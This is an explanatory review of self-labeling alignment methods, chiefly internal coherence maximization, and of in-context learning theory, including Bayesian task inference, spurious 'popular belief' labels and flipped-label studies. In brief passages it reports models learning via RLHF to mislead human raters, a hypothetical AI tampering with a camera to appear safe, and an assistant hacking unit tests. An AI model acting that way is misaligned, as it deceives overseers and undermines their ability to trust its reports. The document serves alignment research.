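# What in-context learning theory predicts about self-labeling alignment objectives

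## What are self-labeling objectives, and why does in-context learning matter to them?

A self-labeling objective is a score, computed from a language model alone, that developers use to choose which of the model's own labels to train it on. A label here is a short judgment about an input, such as True or False for a claim, or A or B for the better of two answers. Developers usually get such labels from people, but a self-labeling method looks for the set of model-generated labels with the best score and trains the model on that set as though someone had checked it. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) introduced a prominent example, internal coherence maximization (ICM), which favors labels that the model can predict from one another. How good such labels are depends on what a model does when it reads labeled examples, which is the subject of in-context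 learning theory.

### Base models, in-context learning and golden labels

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes how language models are trained in two stages. In pretraining, the model receives the opening of a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In fine-tuning, developers shape the model's output toward what they want, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. A base model has only been pretrained.

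A base model continues text. It has had no training to follow instructions, but a developer can still get a task out of it by writing text whose natural continuation is the answer:

```
Claim: The center of the Earth is very hot.  Label: True
Claim: All radioactivity is man-made.  Label: False
Claim: The continents have been moving for millions of years.  Label: True
Claim: Electrons are smaller than atoms.  Label:
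```

The model's answer for the fourth claim is whichever label it assigns the higher probability at the end. This is in-context learning, which means performing a task from examples in the prompt without any change to the model's weights.

Golden labels are labels that researchers treat as correct, either to train a comparison model or to measure accuracy. Their reliability varies a good deal. For school math problems, Wen and colleagues checked final answers and had another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compare the intermediate steps with those in the dataset. For judging which of two chatbot answers is more helpful and harmless, their golden test label is the majority vote of four people. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote their own reference answers for *TruthfulQA*, a test of common misconceptions, and an outside reader who reviewed 100 of the questions disagreed on 7 percent.

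### Why researchers want labels without people

Human labels work well as long as people can judge the inputs, but problems arise when the model has more information about the inputs than its judges do. Burns, Ye and colleagues describe two such problems in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. A model trained to imitate people may reproduce their errors, and a model trained to write what people rate highly may make errors that the raters cannot detect.

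Author identification is a small example of a task that humans judge poorly. Wen and colleagues used it to find out how much a base model already knows. They gave five annotators pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was the man's. The annotators' labels were perfectly consistent with one another but only 60 percent accurate on the test set, where chance is 50 percent. With labels the model wrote for itself, accuracy reached 80 percent, the same as with golden labels. Consistency among the human judges was weak evidence of accuracy here, and the same may be true when the judge is a model.

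*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) traces errors that raters miss to an imperfect training reward, under which models learned to exploit human weaknesses and persuade evaluators of wrong answers. The researchers then substituted a perfect reward, which gave credit only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. This reduced the side effects. On the question-answering task, the models' explanations no longer convinced people, who tended to say they were unsure. However, a perfect reward requires someone who already knows the answers.

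In both of those studies someone did have them. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical case where nobody does. An AI system guards a diamond using plans too complicated for people to follow, and they can see only the camera footage that the system predicts. A plan that tampers with the camera can produce footage just as reassuring as a plan that keeps the diamond safe. If people label the plans from this footage, they will confidently label some of the tampering as safe.

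One response is to train the model only on easy cases, which people can label reliably, and hope that it applies the right rule to the hard ones. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) call this easy-to-hard generalization in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. In one test, they trained a classifier on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to solutions of math word problems. Christiano and colleagues think such generalization is plausible but not guaranteed. A model could answer every easy question correctly and still fail to report tampering that people cannot detect, because the easy set contains no such tampering.

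Self-labeling starts from the hard inputs and uses no correct labels for any task, easy or hard. People still pick the inputs, write the task description ("Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B") and may add simple logical constraints. Wen, Ankner and colleagues concede in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account of the same work, that the method offers only limited control over how the resulting model behaves. Canavan and colleagues point out that developers will most want such methods where they have no correct labels to test against, so a method that has learned the wrong rule may go unnoticed until it fails badly.

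### Two rules that fit the same labels

A method could settle on the wrong rule even if its labels look right, because the same labels can fit more than one rule. In the prompt about the Earth and electrons, True could mean "is true", which is the obvious reading of the three labels, or "is what most people believe". *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) discusses the second meaning as one of several stand-ins for truth.

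*Correct answers to individual factual knowledge questions* (National Science Board, 2020) reports that in 2018, 86 percent of American respondents knew that the center of the Earth is very hot, 68 percent rejected the claim that all radioactivity is man-made, and 79 percent accepted that the continents move. Both rules therefore label these three claims True, False, and True. They differ only on the fourth claim, that electrons are smaller than atoms. It is true, but only 46 percent of respondents said so. A model that has picked up the first rule should therefore write True, and a model that has picked up the second should write False.

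In the theory, a latent task is the rule behind the labels, which the model never observes and has to infer from the examples. The intended task is the rule that the people using the method want, which here is truth. A spurious task is another rule that fits the same labels, or that labels the same inputs just as coherently. The example used throughout is popular belief.

The two rules usually agree, which makes the spurious task hard to get rid of. The survey has a standard index of nine questions, and the rules agree on the six that most respondents answered correctly. They clearly disagree on the question about electrons. The other two are less clear because the survey counts "don't know" as a wrong answer. Only 44 percent correctly rejected the claim that lasers work by focusing sound waves, but the other 56 percent include people with no opinion, so most people may not believe it. The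 claim that antibiotics kill viruses is borderline, with 50 percent answering correctly. The rules presumably agree more often on everyday claims, since quiz questions are only useful if some people get them wrong.

Labeling by majority belief and labeling by truth often give the same result, even on notorious falsehoods. Fortune (2026) reported on a survey of more than 16,000 people in 16 countries, in which seven in ten believed at least one of six widely debunked health claims, but no more than 32 percent believed any single claim. Both rules would therefore label all six False. Lin and colleagues set out to write questions on which belief and truth diverge, such as whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, but they required only that some people would answer incorrectly, not that a majority would.

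Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that better examples can completely fix this. To label claims reliably, researchers need settled, unambiguous ones, which also tend to be in textbooks, easy to verify and accepted by scientists. Researchers can choose claims that lack some of these properties, but nobody could confidently label claims that lacked all of them. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), a study of how models represent true and false statements, likewise acknowledges that it cannot distinguish truth from "commonly believed" because it uses simple, uncontroversial statements.

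Levinstein and Herrmann also show that a rule can match truth on the training claims and fail on others. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, on claims with correct True and False labels. The probes scored 81 to 83 percent on scientific facts from outside their training topics. On negated versions of such facts ("The earth doesn't orbit the sun") they scored 37 to 41 percent, worse than guessing. This is evidence about probes, not prompts, but correct labels can fit a wrong rule in both cases.

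Logical constraints do not remove the ambiguity either. Suppose a method forbids labeling two incompatible answers to one question as True. Both truth and majority belief satisfy this constraint, as long as people do not contradict themselves. Any two majorities share at least one member, who would have to believe both answers. Levinstein and Herrmann make the general point that, for any property *P*, the probability that a claim is true and has *P*, plus the probability that it is false or lacks *P*, equals 1. "True and commonly believed" therefore passes the same test of consistency under negation as "true".

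This matters more because models seem to distinguish popular belief from truth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compares internal signals for what people of a given era believed with internal signals for truth. It finds the two directions nearly at right angles, which means that a statement's position along one reveals little about its position along the other. The match with the running example is loose, because the paper covers past eras rather than present-day majorities, but the result suggests that both rules are available to a model.

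### Reading labels as evidence

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposes that when several latent tasks fit a prompt, the model weighs them all. In this account, a model learns during pretraining to infer what kind of document it is processing, because this helps it predict the next word. A biography, for example, tends to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation. Given a prompt that pairs Albert Einstein with German and Mahatma Gandhi with Indian, the model can use the same kind of inference to identify the pattern and supply Polish for Marie Curie.

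In this account the model gives each latent task some weight before it has read any labels, the prior, and a revised weight afterwards, the posterior. Bayes' rule connects them:

posterior weight of a task ∝ prior weight of the task × probability of the labels under that task

The model predicts the next label by averaging the tasks' predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Whether large models behave this way is an empirical question. Suppose, for illustration, that the prior puts 60 percent on truth and 40 percent on popular belief, and that a labeler following either rule errs 5 percent of the time. Each of the three labels in the prompt then has probability 0.95 under both tasks, so the probabilities cancel and the posterior stays at 60 to 40. Thirty more labels on which the tasks agree would not change it. For electrons, the model predicts True with probability 0.6 × 0.95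 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59.

Now a physicist adds the correct label, True, to the electron claim. That label is 19 times as probable under truth as under popular belief (0.95 against 0.05), so the odds on truth rise from 1.5 to 28.5, a posterior of about 97 percent. Labels on which the two rules agree could not have raised the odds, however many there were.

When the labels don't determine which feature of the data a model picks up, the outcome depends on the model's existing inclinations. Researchers use "salience" to mean how readily a model settles on a feature without the labels forcing it to. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* reports experiments in which label-free methods found some other prominent feature instead of knowledge, and Canavan and colleagues list human beliefs among the features that might be more salient than truth. Wen and colleagues built a case where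 the intended task has no salience. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentions the sun, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. As they had expected, ICM did no better than random guessing, because nothing in the poems or the instructions indicated that preference.

In the electron example, a physicist supplied the decisive label. A self-labeling method uses the model's own best guess instead, which for electrons is True, at 59 percent. If the method writes that guess into the prompt and the model reads it like any other label, the posterior on truth rises to the same 97 percent, though nobody has checked anything about electrons. With the prior reversed, at 40 percent on truth and 60 percent on popular belief, the same steps would write False and raise the posterior on popular belief to 97 percent. Actual methods score whole sets of labels together instead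 of adding one guess at a time, and that may change the result. But they raise the same question of what happens when a model reads labels as evidence about a task and also supplies those labels.

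## How does internal coherence maximization choose labels?

Wen and colleagues published internal coherence maximization in June 2025 and revised their paper in January 2026. The method searches for a set of mutually predictable labels with few contradictions. The model's weights stay fixed during the search. Developers then fine-tune the model on the chosen labels or put them in a prompt as examples.

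### The score

To measure mutual predictability, ICM hides one label, places all the other labeled examples in the prompt, and records the probability that the base model assigns to the hidden label. It repeats this for every label and adds up the logarithms:

predictability(D) = Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labeled examples in D)

Here D is the labeled set, xᵢ is an input and yᵢ its label. The sum is zero if the model assigns probability 1 to every label, and it falls as labels get harder to predict. Wen and colleagues expect a high value when the labels reflect a single concept, because the model can then predict each one from the rest. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) likens this sum to pseudo-likelihood, an easier-to-compute substitute for the joint probability of the whole set.

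The other part of the score counts contradictions. For each task, the researchers specify which pairs of labels clash. Two solutions to one math problem cannot both be True if their final answers differ, and "A is better than B" cannot be True together with "B is better than A". The full score is

U(D) = α × predictability(D) − inconsistencies(D)

where α sets the balance between the two parts. Wen and colleagues start with α = 50 and sometimes lower it to 20 or 30.

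The revised paper illustrates the score with four statements about honesty and hacking unit tests, which are automatic checks on a program. The version here has its own wording and invented probabilities. Suppose a coding assistant has tricked the tests into passing, and the model must label these claims:

1. Hiding the hack is more honest than admitting it.
2. Admitting the hack is more honest than hiding it.
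3. Reporting that the code works is more honest than reporting that it is broken.
4. Reporting that the code is broken is more honest than reporting that it works.

Claims 1 and 2 contradict each other, as do claims 3 and 4. The formula counts each clash twice, once from either side.

| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Assumed probability of each label, given the other three | Predictability | Inconsistencies | U at α = 50 |
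|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 0 | −10.3 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.70 | −1.43 | 0 | −71.3 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.30 | −4.82 | 0 | −240.8 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.90 | −0.42 | 4 | −25.1 |

The sensible labeling scores highest. The second row reverses all of those labels and also contains no contradictions, so it scores lower only because the model is worse at predicting labels that follow a reversed notion of honesty. The last row scores fairly well because the model tends to predict a fourth True after three.

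At α = 50 the penalty for contradictions is small. If the repeated Trues made each label 99 percent predictable, the last row would score −6.0 and beat the sensible labeling. Wen and colleagues found that maximizing U alone left many contradictions, so they added a separate repair step to the search.

### The search

With two possible labels per input, 2,560 inputs allow 2 to the power of 2,560 labelings, far too many to score. ICM instead builds up a set gradually, using a rule from simulated annealing, a search technique that sometimes accepts a worse solution to avoid getting stuck. The search runs as follows:

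1. Give a few inputs, usually eight, random labels and repair any contradictions.
2. Sample an input, which may already have a label.
3. Put the other labeled examples in the prompt and give the input its most probable label.
4. Repair any contradictions that the new label causes.
5. Compute Δ, the change in U. If Δ is positive, keep the new set. Otherwise, keep it with probability exp(Δ/T), where the "temperature" T falls as the search goes on. Return to step 2.

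The number of starting labels is a compromise. Wen and colleagues found that with no starting labels, the model had too little context to understand the task and performed near chance. Labeling every input at the start, either randomly or with the model's own guesses made without examples, often trapped the search in a poor labeling. A few labels can help even when they are random, because they show the model the format and the kind of question. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found that four randomly labeled examples raised accuracy by about 10 points on math solutions and 13 on TruthfulQA over a prompt with no examples.

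Wen and colleagues illustrate the repair step with arithmetic. Suppose the set already contains "5 + 5 = 8" and "3 + 4 = 7", both labeled True, and the search adds "5 + 5 = 10" as True. The two sums for 5 + 5 contradict each other, so ICM compares the consistent alternatives, such as keeping 8 as True and making 10 False, or the reverse, and picks the one with the higher U. Since "3 + 4 = 7" is True, a model that can do arithmetic should find the correct sum easier to predict. Repair comes before the decision to accept or reject, so a new label can overturn an old one that contradicts it. To make use of this, the search favors unlabeled inputs that share a constraint with labeled ones, for example by giving them 100 times the usual sampling weight.

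The acceptance rule favors labels that the model is confident about. The temperature starts at 10 and, by the published formula, falls to about 1.8 by the hundredth step. If the model gives a new label a probability of 0.95 and the label doesn't change the predictability of the others, U falls by 2.6. The search then accepts the label 77 percent of the time at the first step and 24 percent at the hundredth. With a probability of 0.60, it accepts the label 8 percent of the time at the first step and less than one time in a million at the hundredth. Shrivastava and colleagues hypothesized that the rule makes ICM label easy questions before hard ones. The actual searches were less strict than this arithmetic suggests, averaging between 2.0 and 3.9 iterations per label on sets of 128 inputs. This may be because new labels often made the old ones more predictable, which raises U.

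Scoring takes a lot of computation because each iteration recomputes the predictability of every label in the set. Shrivastava and colleagues estimate that a final set of *n* labels takes at least *n*/2 runs of the model per label, so the total number of runs grows with the square of *n*. Labeling 256 examples with a 70-billion-parameter model took them hours on four high-end graphics processors.

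### Why the search needs in-context learning

ICM only measures how the model's prediction for one input changes when the prompt contains the other labels. It never prompts the model to rate how consistent a set of labels is. If a model ignored the examples in its prompt, each label's probability would not depend on the other labels, and mutual predictability would reduce to the model's separate guesses about each input.

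On the Bayesian account, a label is easy to predict when the other labels clearly indicate one task and the label fits that task. It is also easy to predict when the other labels are consistent with several tasks but all of those tasks would produce it.

In the small example of the survey claims, the score only adds up what the model already expects. Suppose the prior is 60 percent on truth and 40 percent on popular belief. The labels of the three claims on which the rules agree then each have a probability of 0.95, whichever label the electron claim gets. The electron claim has a probability of 0.59 as True and 0.41 as False. Summing the log probabilities gives a predictability of −0.68 for the set with True and −1.05 for the set with False, so ICM prefers True, the correct label. If the prior is reversed, ICM prefers the wrong label by the same margin.

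Because every label is scored against the others, the labeled examples must all fit in the model's context window at once. Wen and colleagues list this as a limitation for long inputs.

### Benchmark results

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on three tasks, which they turned into True or False questions: whether a solution to a school math problem is correct (GSM8K verification), whether an answer to a TruthfulQA question is correct, and whether one chatbot response is more helpful and harmless than another (Alpaca). They used the base versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion parameters for the math task and 70 billion for the other two. They then fine-tuned the same model on different sets of labels and compared accuracy on held-out questions.

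| Task | Training examples | Test examples | ICM labels | Golden or human labels | GPT-4o labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GSM8K verification | 2,560 | 2,971 | 77.0% | 78.1% (golden) | 75.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 2,560 | 1,000 | 90.9% | 92.0% (golden) | 81.9% |
| Alpaca | 2,048 | 933 | 68.0% | 65.5% (human) | 65.2% |

ICM came within 1.1 points of golden labels on the first two tasks. On Alpaca it beat human labels by 2.5 points, but those labels are a weaker standard because each came from one annotator, while the test labels were majority votes. The Alpaca test set is also small, so each figure has a sampling error of about 1.5 points. Using only the base model, ICM did better on all three tasks than labels from GPT-4o, a commercial chat model trained with extensive human feedback (last column).

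Without examples in the prompt, the base models scored about 48 percent on the math task, 60 percent on TruthfulQA and 50 percent on Alpaca. These baselines may be too low. Shrivastava and colleagues found that the prompts ended in a stray space, after which Llama models tend to predict a number instead of a word. Removing the space improved accuracy slightly when the prompt had no examples, and more when it had randomly labeled examples.

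TruthfulQA has a more serious problem, because the consistency check contains information about the correct answers. Wen and colleagues say the constraint forbids labeling two different answers to one question as correct. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, however, the check groups answers by their golden labels and requires the same label within a group and opposite labels across opposite groups. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that does not host its national government, and London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all answers in one group. If a model confidently labels London as wrong, the check determines the labels for the other three, so the model does not have to judge them.

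The 90.9 percent on TruthfulQA is therefore not a fully unsupervised result, and the leak may explain part of ICM's nine-point lead over GPT-4o's labels. Wen and colleagues had suspected that their results were too good to be true. They reran the experiment on different datasets, a coauthor replicated the findings with separate code, and they tried the algorithm on a copy of the data without labels. Deleting the labels would not have removed the leak if the groups remained in the file. The math check uses only the final answers and the Alpaca check uses only the order of the responses, so neither has this problem.

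Other teams have since applied the search to questions about values. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei) used it on everyday moral judgments with four base models, and at least 81 percent of each model's labels matched human judgments. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, ICM raised accuracy from 65 to 86 percent on commonsense morality but only from 52 to 60 percent on utilitarian comparisons of which outcome is more pleasant. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) had a model predict how people in different countries answer survey questions. The model was right 71.7 percent of the time with ICM-labeled examples in the prompt, compared with 71.2 percent with examples labeled from the survey data.

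### Predicting an author's gender

The blog post experiment tests whether ICM can surpass human judges. The only constraint on ICM's labels was that the two posts in a pair could not both be labeled as the man's. ICM reached about 80 percent accuracy, against 60 percent for the five human annotators, but the annotators labeled only 100 test pairs, so their figure has a margin of error of roughly 10 points. They also labeled 48 training pairs with 53.8 percent accuracy, and prompting the model with those labels did not bring out what it could do.

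The advantage over people is large, but ICM may have contributed less of it than it appeared to in the original comparison. Wen and colleagues measured about 65 percent for the base model without examples. Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75 percent, perhaps partly because they used a different prompt format, and about 78 percent with many golden examples. By their figures, the model was already well ahead of the annotators before any search, with only about three points left to gain.

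### Bad starting labels

ICM begins by labeling eight examples at random, so all eight labels will be wrong in about one of every 256 runs. Wen and colleagues tested how the starting labels affect accuracy, using TruthfulQA and the 8-billion-parameter model. Random starting labels led to about the same average accuracy as golden ones, with slightly more variation between runs. Entirely wrong starting labels caused only a moderate drop. They attribute this to the fact that the search can revisit and correct early labels.

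The leak in the TruthfulQA check may have helped too, since one confident correct label can fix a whole group of answers. Even so, the recovery is hard to explain with the simplest version of the Bayesian account. Suppose again that a labeler errs 5 percent of the time, and compare the true task with a reversed one that labels true claims False and false claims True. Each wrong label favors the reversed task by 19 to 1, and eight of them favor it by about 17 billion to 1. Random labels can also favor it strongly. More than a third of random starts have at least five wrong labels out of eight, which favors the reversed task by at least 361 to 1. If models infer tasks in this way, they must either give the reversed task a very small prior or treat each label as much weaker evidence than these odds assume.

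## Does in-context learning work by inferring a task?

The example labels in a prompt shift a language model's predictions toward some tasks and away from others, often in the direction Bayes' rule predicts, although models do not follow the rule exactly. How closely they follow it matters for self-labeling, because mutual predictability depends entirely on how the labels change the model's predictions.

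### The latent concept theory

Xie and colleagues wanted to explain why language models can use prompts that list unrelated people and their nationalities, even though such lists are rare in pretraining text. After "Albert Einstein was German", a real biography would probably turn to his occupation, not to Mahatma Gandhi.

In their theory, what a model learns to infer about a pretraining document is a hidden concept, which determines how likely each word is to follow another. The examples in a prompt also share a concept, so the model can infer that one in the same way. If each concept is a task, the prediction for a new input *x* is

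p(y | x, examples) = Σ p(y | x, task) × p(task | examples)

where the sum runs over all tasks. The first factor is the probability of label *y* under one task, and the second is that task's posterior weight. This is the weighted average that gave 59 percent for the electron claim.

Xie and colleagues proved that the model's predictions become as accurate as the task allows as the number of examples in the prompt grows. The proof assumes that the model has learned the pretraining distribution perfectly and that this distribution includes the prompt's concept. It also assumes that each example reveals more about the concept than the unnatural jumps between examples obscure. Longer examples make this condition easier to meet because the wording of the inputs, like the labels, is evidence about the task.

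To test the theory, the researchers built GINC, a synthetic dataset of about 10 million tokens in 1,000 documents, generated from five concepts. Small models trained on it became more accurate as the number of examples in the prompt grew from 0 to 64. In-context learning failed when the pretraining data had only one concept, when the data contained every possible transition between tokens but in random order, and when the prompts came from concepts absent from pretraining. The mixture of concepts therefore seems to have been essential, at least in data designed to have one.

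Ordinary text lacks such a tidy structure, and *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) notes that the proof does not cover arbitrary natural-language prompts. It also describes newer "Bayesian wind tunnels", controlled tasks in which researchers can calculate the correct posterior and compare it with the predictions of a small model built on the Transformer, the standard architecture for language models. These tests show that a trained model can approximate Bayesian prediction, but they don't show how often large models do so on everyday prompts.

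There is also a general reason to expect something like Bayesian inference. If each training prompt comes from a task drawn at random from a fixed mixture, the Bayesian predictor has the lowest average squared error, so training that reduces this error should push a model toward it. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, use this fact to split a model's error into two parts: the gap between the model and the ideal Bayesian predictor, which shrinks with more pretraining, and the remaining uncertainty about the task, which only more examples in the prompt can reduce. Despite the title, their bound on the first part covers only a simplified Transformer that averages its examples and so cannot take their order into account.

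### Recognizing a known task and learning a new one

The failure on unseen concepts in GINC suggests that examples only help a model find a task it already knows. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) tested this on larger models by separating two abilities. In task recognition, the model identifies the task from the kinds of inputs and labels it sees, then relies on what it learned in pretraining. For example, movie reviews labeled "positive" or "negative" reveal a sentiment task even if every label is wrong. In task learning, the model picks up a new rule from how inputs are paired with labels.

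The experiments used 16 classification datasets and three model families. With random labels, the models could only recognize the task, because the pairing of inputs and labels carried no information. Accuracy stayed roughly flat as models grew and examples were added, although even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, beat chance by about 10 points. In another condition, arbitrary symbols replaced the usual label words and the prompt didn't describe the task, so the models had to learn the mapping from the pairs. Here the larger models improved steadily with more examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models were as accurate as they were with correct labels in ordinary words.

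The boundary between the two abilities is less clear than the experiment suggests. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a model might handle arbitrary symbols by matching them to concepts from pretraining, which would be a more advanced form of recognition. But *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) finds that the two abilities develop differently and compete during pretraining. Stronger competition is associated with worse in-context learning.

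Telling truth from popular belief falls somewhere between recognizing a task and learning one. A model may know both tasks from pretraining, but both use the same claims and label words, so only the pairing of claims with labels can separate them. A model capable only of task recognition, in Pan and colleagues' sense, would make the same predictions whichever rule had produced the labels. ICM therefore needs a model that uses the pairing, even if it never needs one that learns an unfamiliar task.

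### Random and flipped labels

Early evidence suggested that models hardly use the pairing between inputs and labels. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels with random ones in prompts that usually contained 16 examples. They tested six language models, each in two ways, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Random labels lowered performance by 0 to 5 points, with averages of 2.6 for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice. Other changes to the examples lowered it more. Replacing the inputs with sentences from an unrelated source reduced performance by 3 to 16 points in most of the setups they compared, and replacing the labels with random English words reduced it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly.

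Some researchers took this result as support for Xie and colleagues, since examples can identify a known task without correct labels. But the result raises the same difficulty as ICM's recovery from bad starting labels, because by a simple Bayesian calculation, 16 wrong labels should make a model get nearly everything wrong. In Min and colleagues' experiments, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, lost nearly 10 points on classification when every label was wrong, but still did better than with no examples.

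Pan and colleagues found that the performance gap between correct and random labels widened with model size and with the number of examples. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, ran a more demanding test, flipping a growing share of the labels, up to all of them, with 16 examples per class. They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the flipped ones would fall below 50 percent. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 percent with correct labels to 22.5 percent with every label flipped. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31 percent. GPT-3 models and other small ones fell no lower than about chance, so flipped labels made their answers less accurate but didn't reverse them.

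Further training can weaken or restore this ability. PaLM models with instruction tuning (training to follow written instructions) never fell clearly below chance in the same test. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that training on tasks with arbitrary symbols as labels restores the ability, even though that training included no flipped labels. These results suggest that base models, which ICM uses, may be better suited to using labels as evidence than chat models of the same size.

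Results for newer small models are mixed. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight models of 1 to 12 billion parameters with up to eight flipped examples. On movie-review sentiment, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 92.5 percent with eight correct examples and 47.4 percent with eight flipped ones. The flipped labels had a large effect, but they brought the model close to chance and did not get it to apply the reversed rule. Krishna Kumar concludes that such models cannot override the meanings of label words, and cites an "override rate" of zero. But that rate counts only answers that match both the true label and its flipped version, which is impossible, so it would be zero for any model. The prompts also began by asking for the sentiment of the review, which gave the models evidence for the ordinary task alongside the flipped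 labels.

*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports the opposite result. On tasks that require understanding a text, all the models tested learned the flipped labels from examples, including models of about 1 billion parameters that replace some or all of the Transformer's attention with another mechanism. So a model's ability to follow flipped labels does not depend on size alone. The task and prompt probably matter too.

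Labels can also strongly affect a model's answers without giving it useful information. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six base models of up to 8 billion parameters eight examples that all had the same label, such as "cat". On test items whose correct answer was the other label, "dog", accuracy was at most 12 percent. Liu concedes that a Bayesian would expect this, because identical labels are strong evidence for a task that always gives the same answer. For the same reason, a set of labels that are all True can score well in ICM.

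Liu's main objection to the Bayesian account comes from a test with nonsense labels. When the examples were labeled with a mix of five words such as "foo" and "vex", four models put 42 to 67 percent of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2 percent on "dog". Liu argues that a Bayesian learner should have ignored the varied nonsense and answered sensibly. That argument seems hasty, because even labels that don't distinguish one animal from another are good evidence about which words the task uses as answers.

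### The martingale test

A more direct test of the Bayesian account is to have a model sample a label from its own predictions, add it to the prompt and predict again. If the model follows Bayes' rule, it cannot learn anything on average from data it made up. Under this condition, called the martingale property, a sampled label can raise or lower a prediction, but the changes must average to zero over all possible samples.

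The electron claim shows how the cancellation works. The model starts with 60 percent of its weight on truth and 40 percent on popular belief, and predicts True with probability 0.59.

| Sampled label | Probability of sampling it | Weight on truth afterwards |
|---|---:|---:|
| True | 0.59 | 96.6% |
| False | 0.41 | 7.3% |
| Average over both | | 60.0% |

The average equals the weight the model started with. But ICM always fills in the most probable label, so only the first row applies and the weight on truth rises every time. Even a perfect Bayesian that treated its own choice as an independent observation would become more confident without learning anything.

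Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether real models have the martingale property. To show why the property matters, they describe a company that has results for 50 patients halfway through a drug trial and uses a language model to simulate the other 50. If the model violates the property, its forecast can drift as it simulates more patients, even though no new patient has taken the drug. The forecast may also depend on which patient it simulates first.

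In the simplest experiment, Falck and colleagues showed models 50 results from a coin with a fixed bias and had them generate more. Over 25 generated results, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor, with GPT-4 as the main exception. Over 100, more models drifted outside that range. With numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 deviated clearly in the main test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also deviated on short text records of symptoms and diseases. The researchers conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

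This rules out exact Bayesian inference for the models and data the researchers used. But the data were deliberately simple and synthetic. The researchers also suggest that instruction tuning may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than the largest GPT-3 on coin flips. None of the tests involved choosing between two meaningful tasks, such as reporting what is true and reporting what most people believe.

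A model can also fail the test and still predict almost as well as a Bayesian. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, measured the gap in bits of prediction loss, where guessing a fair coin flip has a loss of 1 bit. Two Qwen2.5 models read 256 symbols from a random source and predicted the next one. After a small adjustment to keep every probability above zero, their loss was only 0.011 to 0.039 bits above the ideal. With few examples, the models were also much closer to the Bayesian answer than to a tally of past frequencies, which gives zero probability to any symbol that has not yet appeared.

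These results are compatible with those of Falck and colleagues because Chlon and colleagues scored single predictions from given data, while Falck and colleagues let models build on their own output, where small errors can accumulate. A self-labeling search is closer to the second setup.

### Rival accounts

Another account of in-context learning is that the model fits a function to the examples by gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights in small steps during training. Here the weights stay fixed, and the steps happen in the model's activations as it reads the prompt. *Context Collapse* (2026) reviews the evidence, much of which comes from linear regression, the task of fitting a linear function to numerical data. Akyürek and colleagues showed that Transformers trained on this task can imitate gradient descent and ridge regression, a standard statistical method. Ahn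 and colleagues proved that the best one-layer Transformer in their setting performs one step of gradient descent, and that each additional layer can perform another.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Ridge regression gives the same answer as Bayesian inference with normally distributed noise and a normal prior on the coefficients. A Transformer that reaches this answer by gradient descent is therefore also doing Bayesian inference, and the two accounts describe the same behavior at different levels. They do conflict when a model fits a function that was not in any of its pretraining tasks.

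Which of these happens depends partly on pretraining. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning*, describe an experiment by Raventós and colleagues that varied the number of linear functions in the training data. With few functions, the model behaved like a Bayesian estimator limited to those functions, while with many it behaved like ordinary least squares, which can fit new ones. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) combines the two patterns by describing a model's behavior, in three settings, as a weighted mixture of a predictor that has memorized the training tasks and one that generalizes beyond them. Both predictors are Bayesian but have different priors, and pretraining determines the weight of each.

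Much of this work uses small models trained from scratch on numerical tasks, so it cannot show which computation a large language model performs when it labels claims. A self-labeling argument may not depend on the answer, because labels in the prompt shift the prediction toward functions that fit them whether the model infers a task or performs gradient descent.

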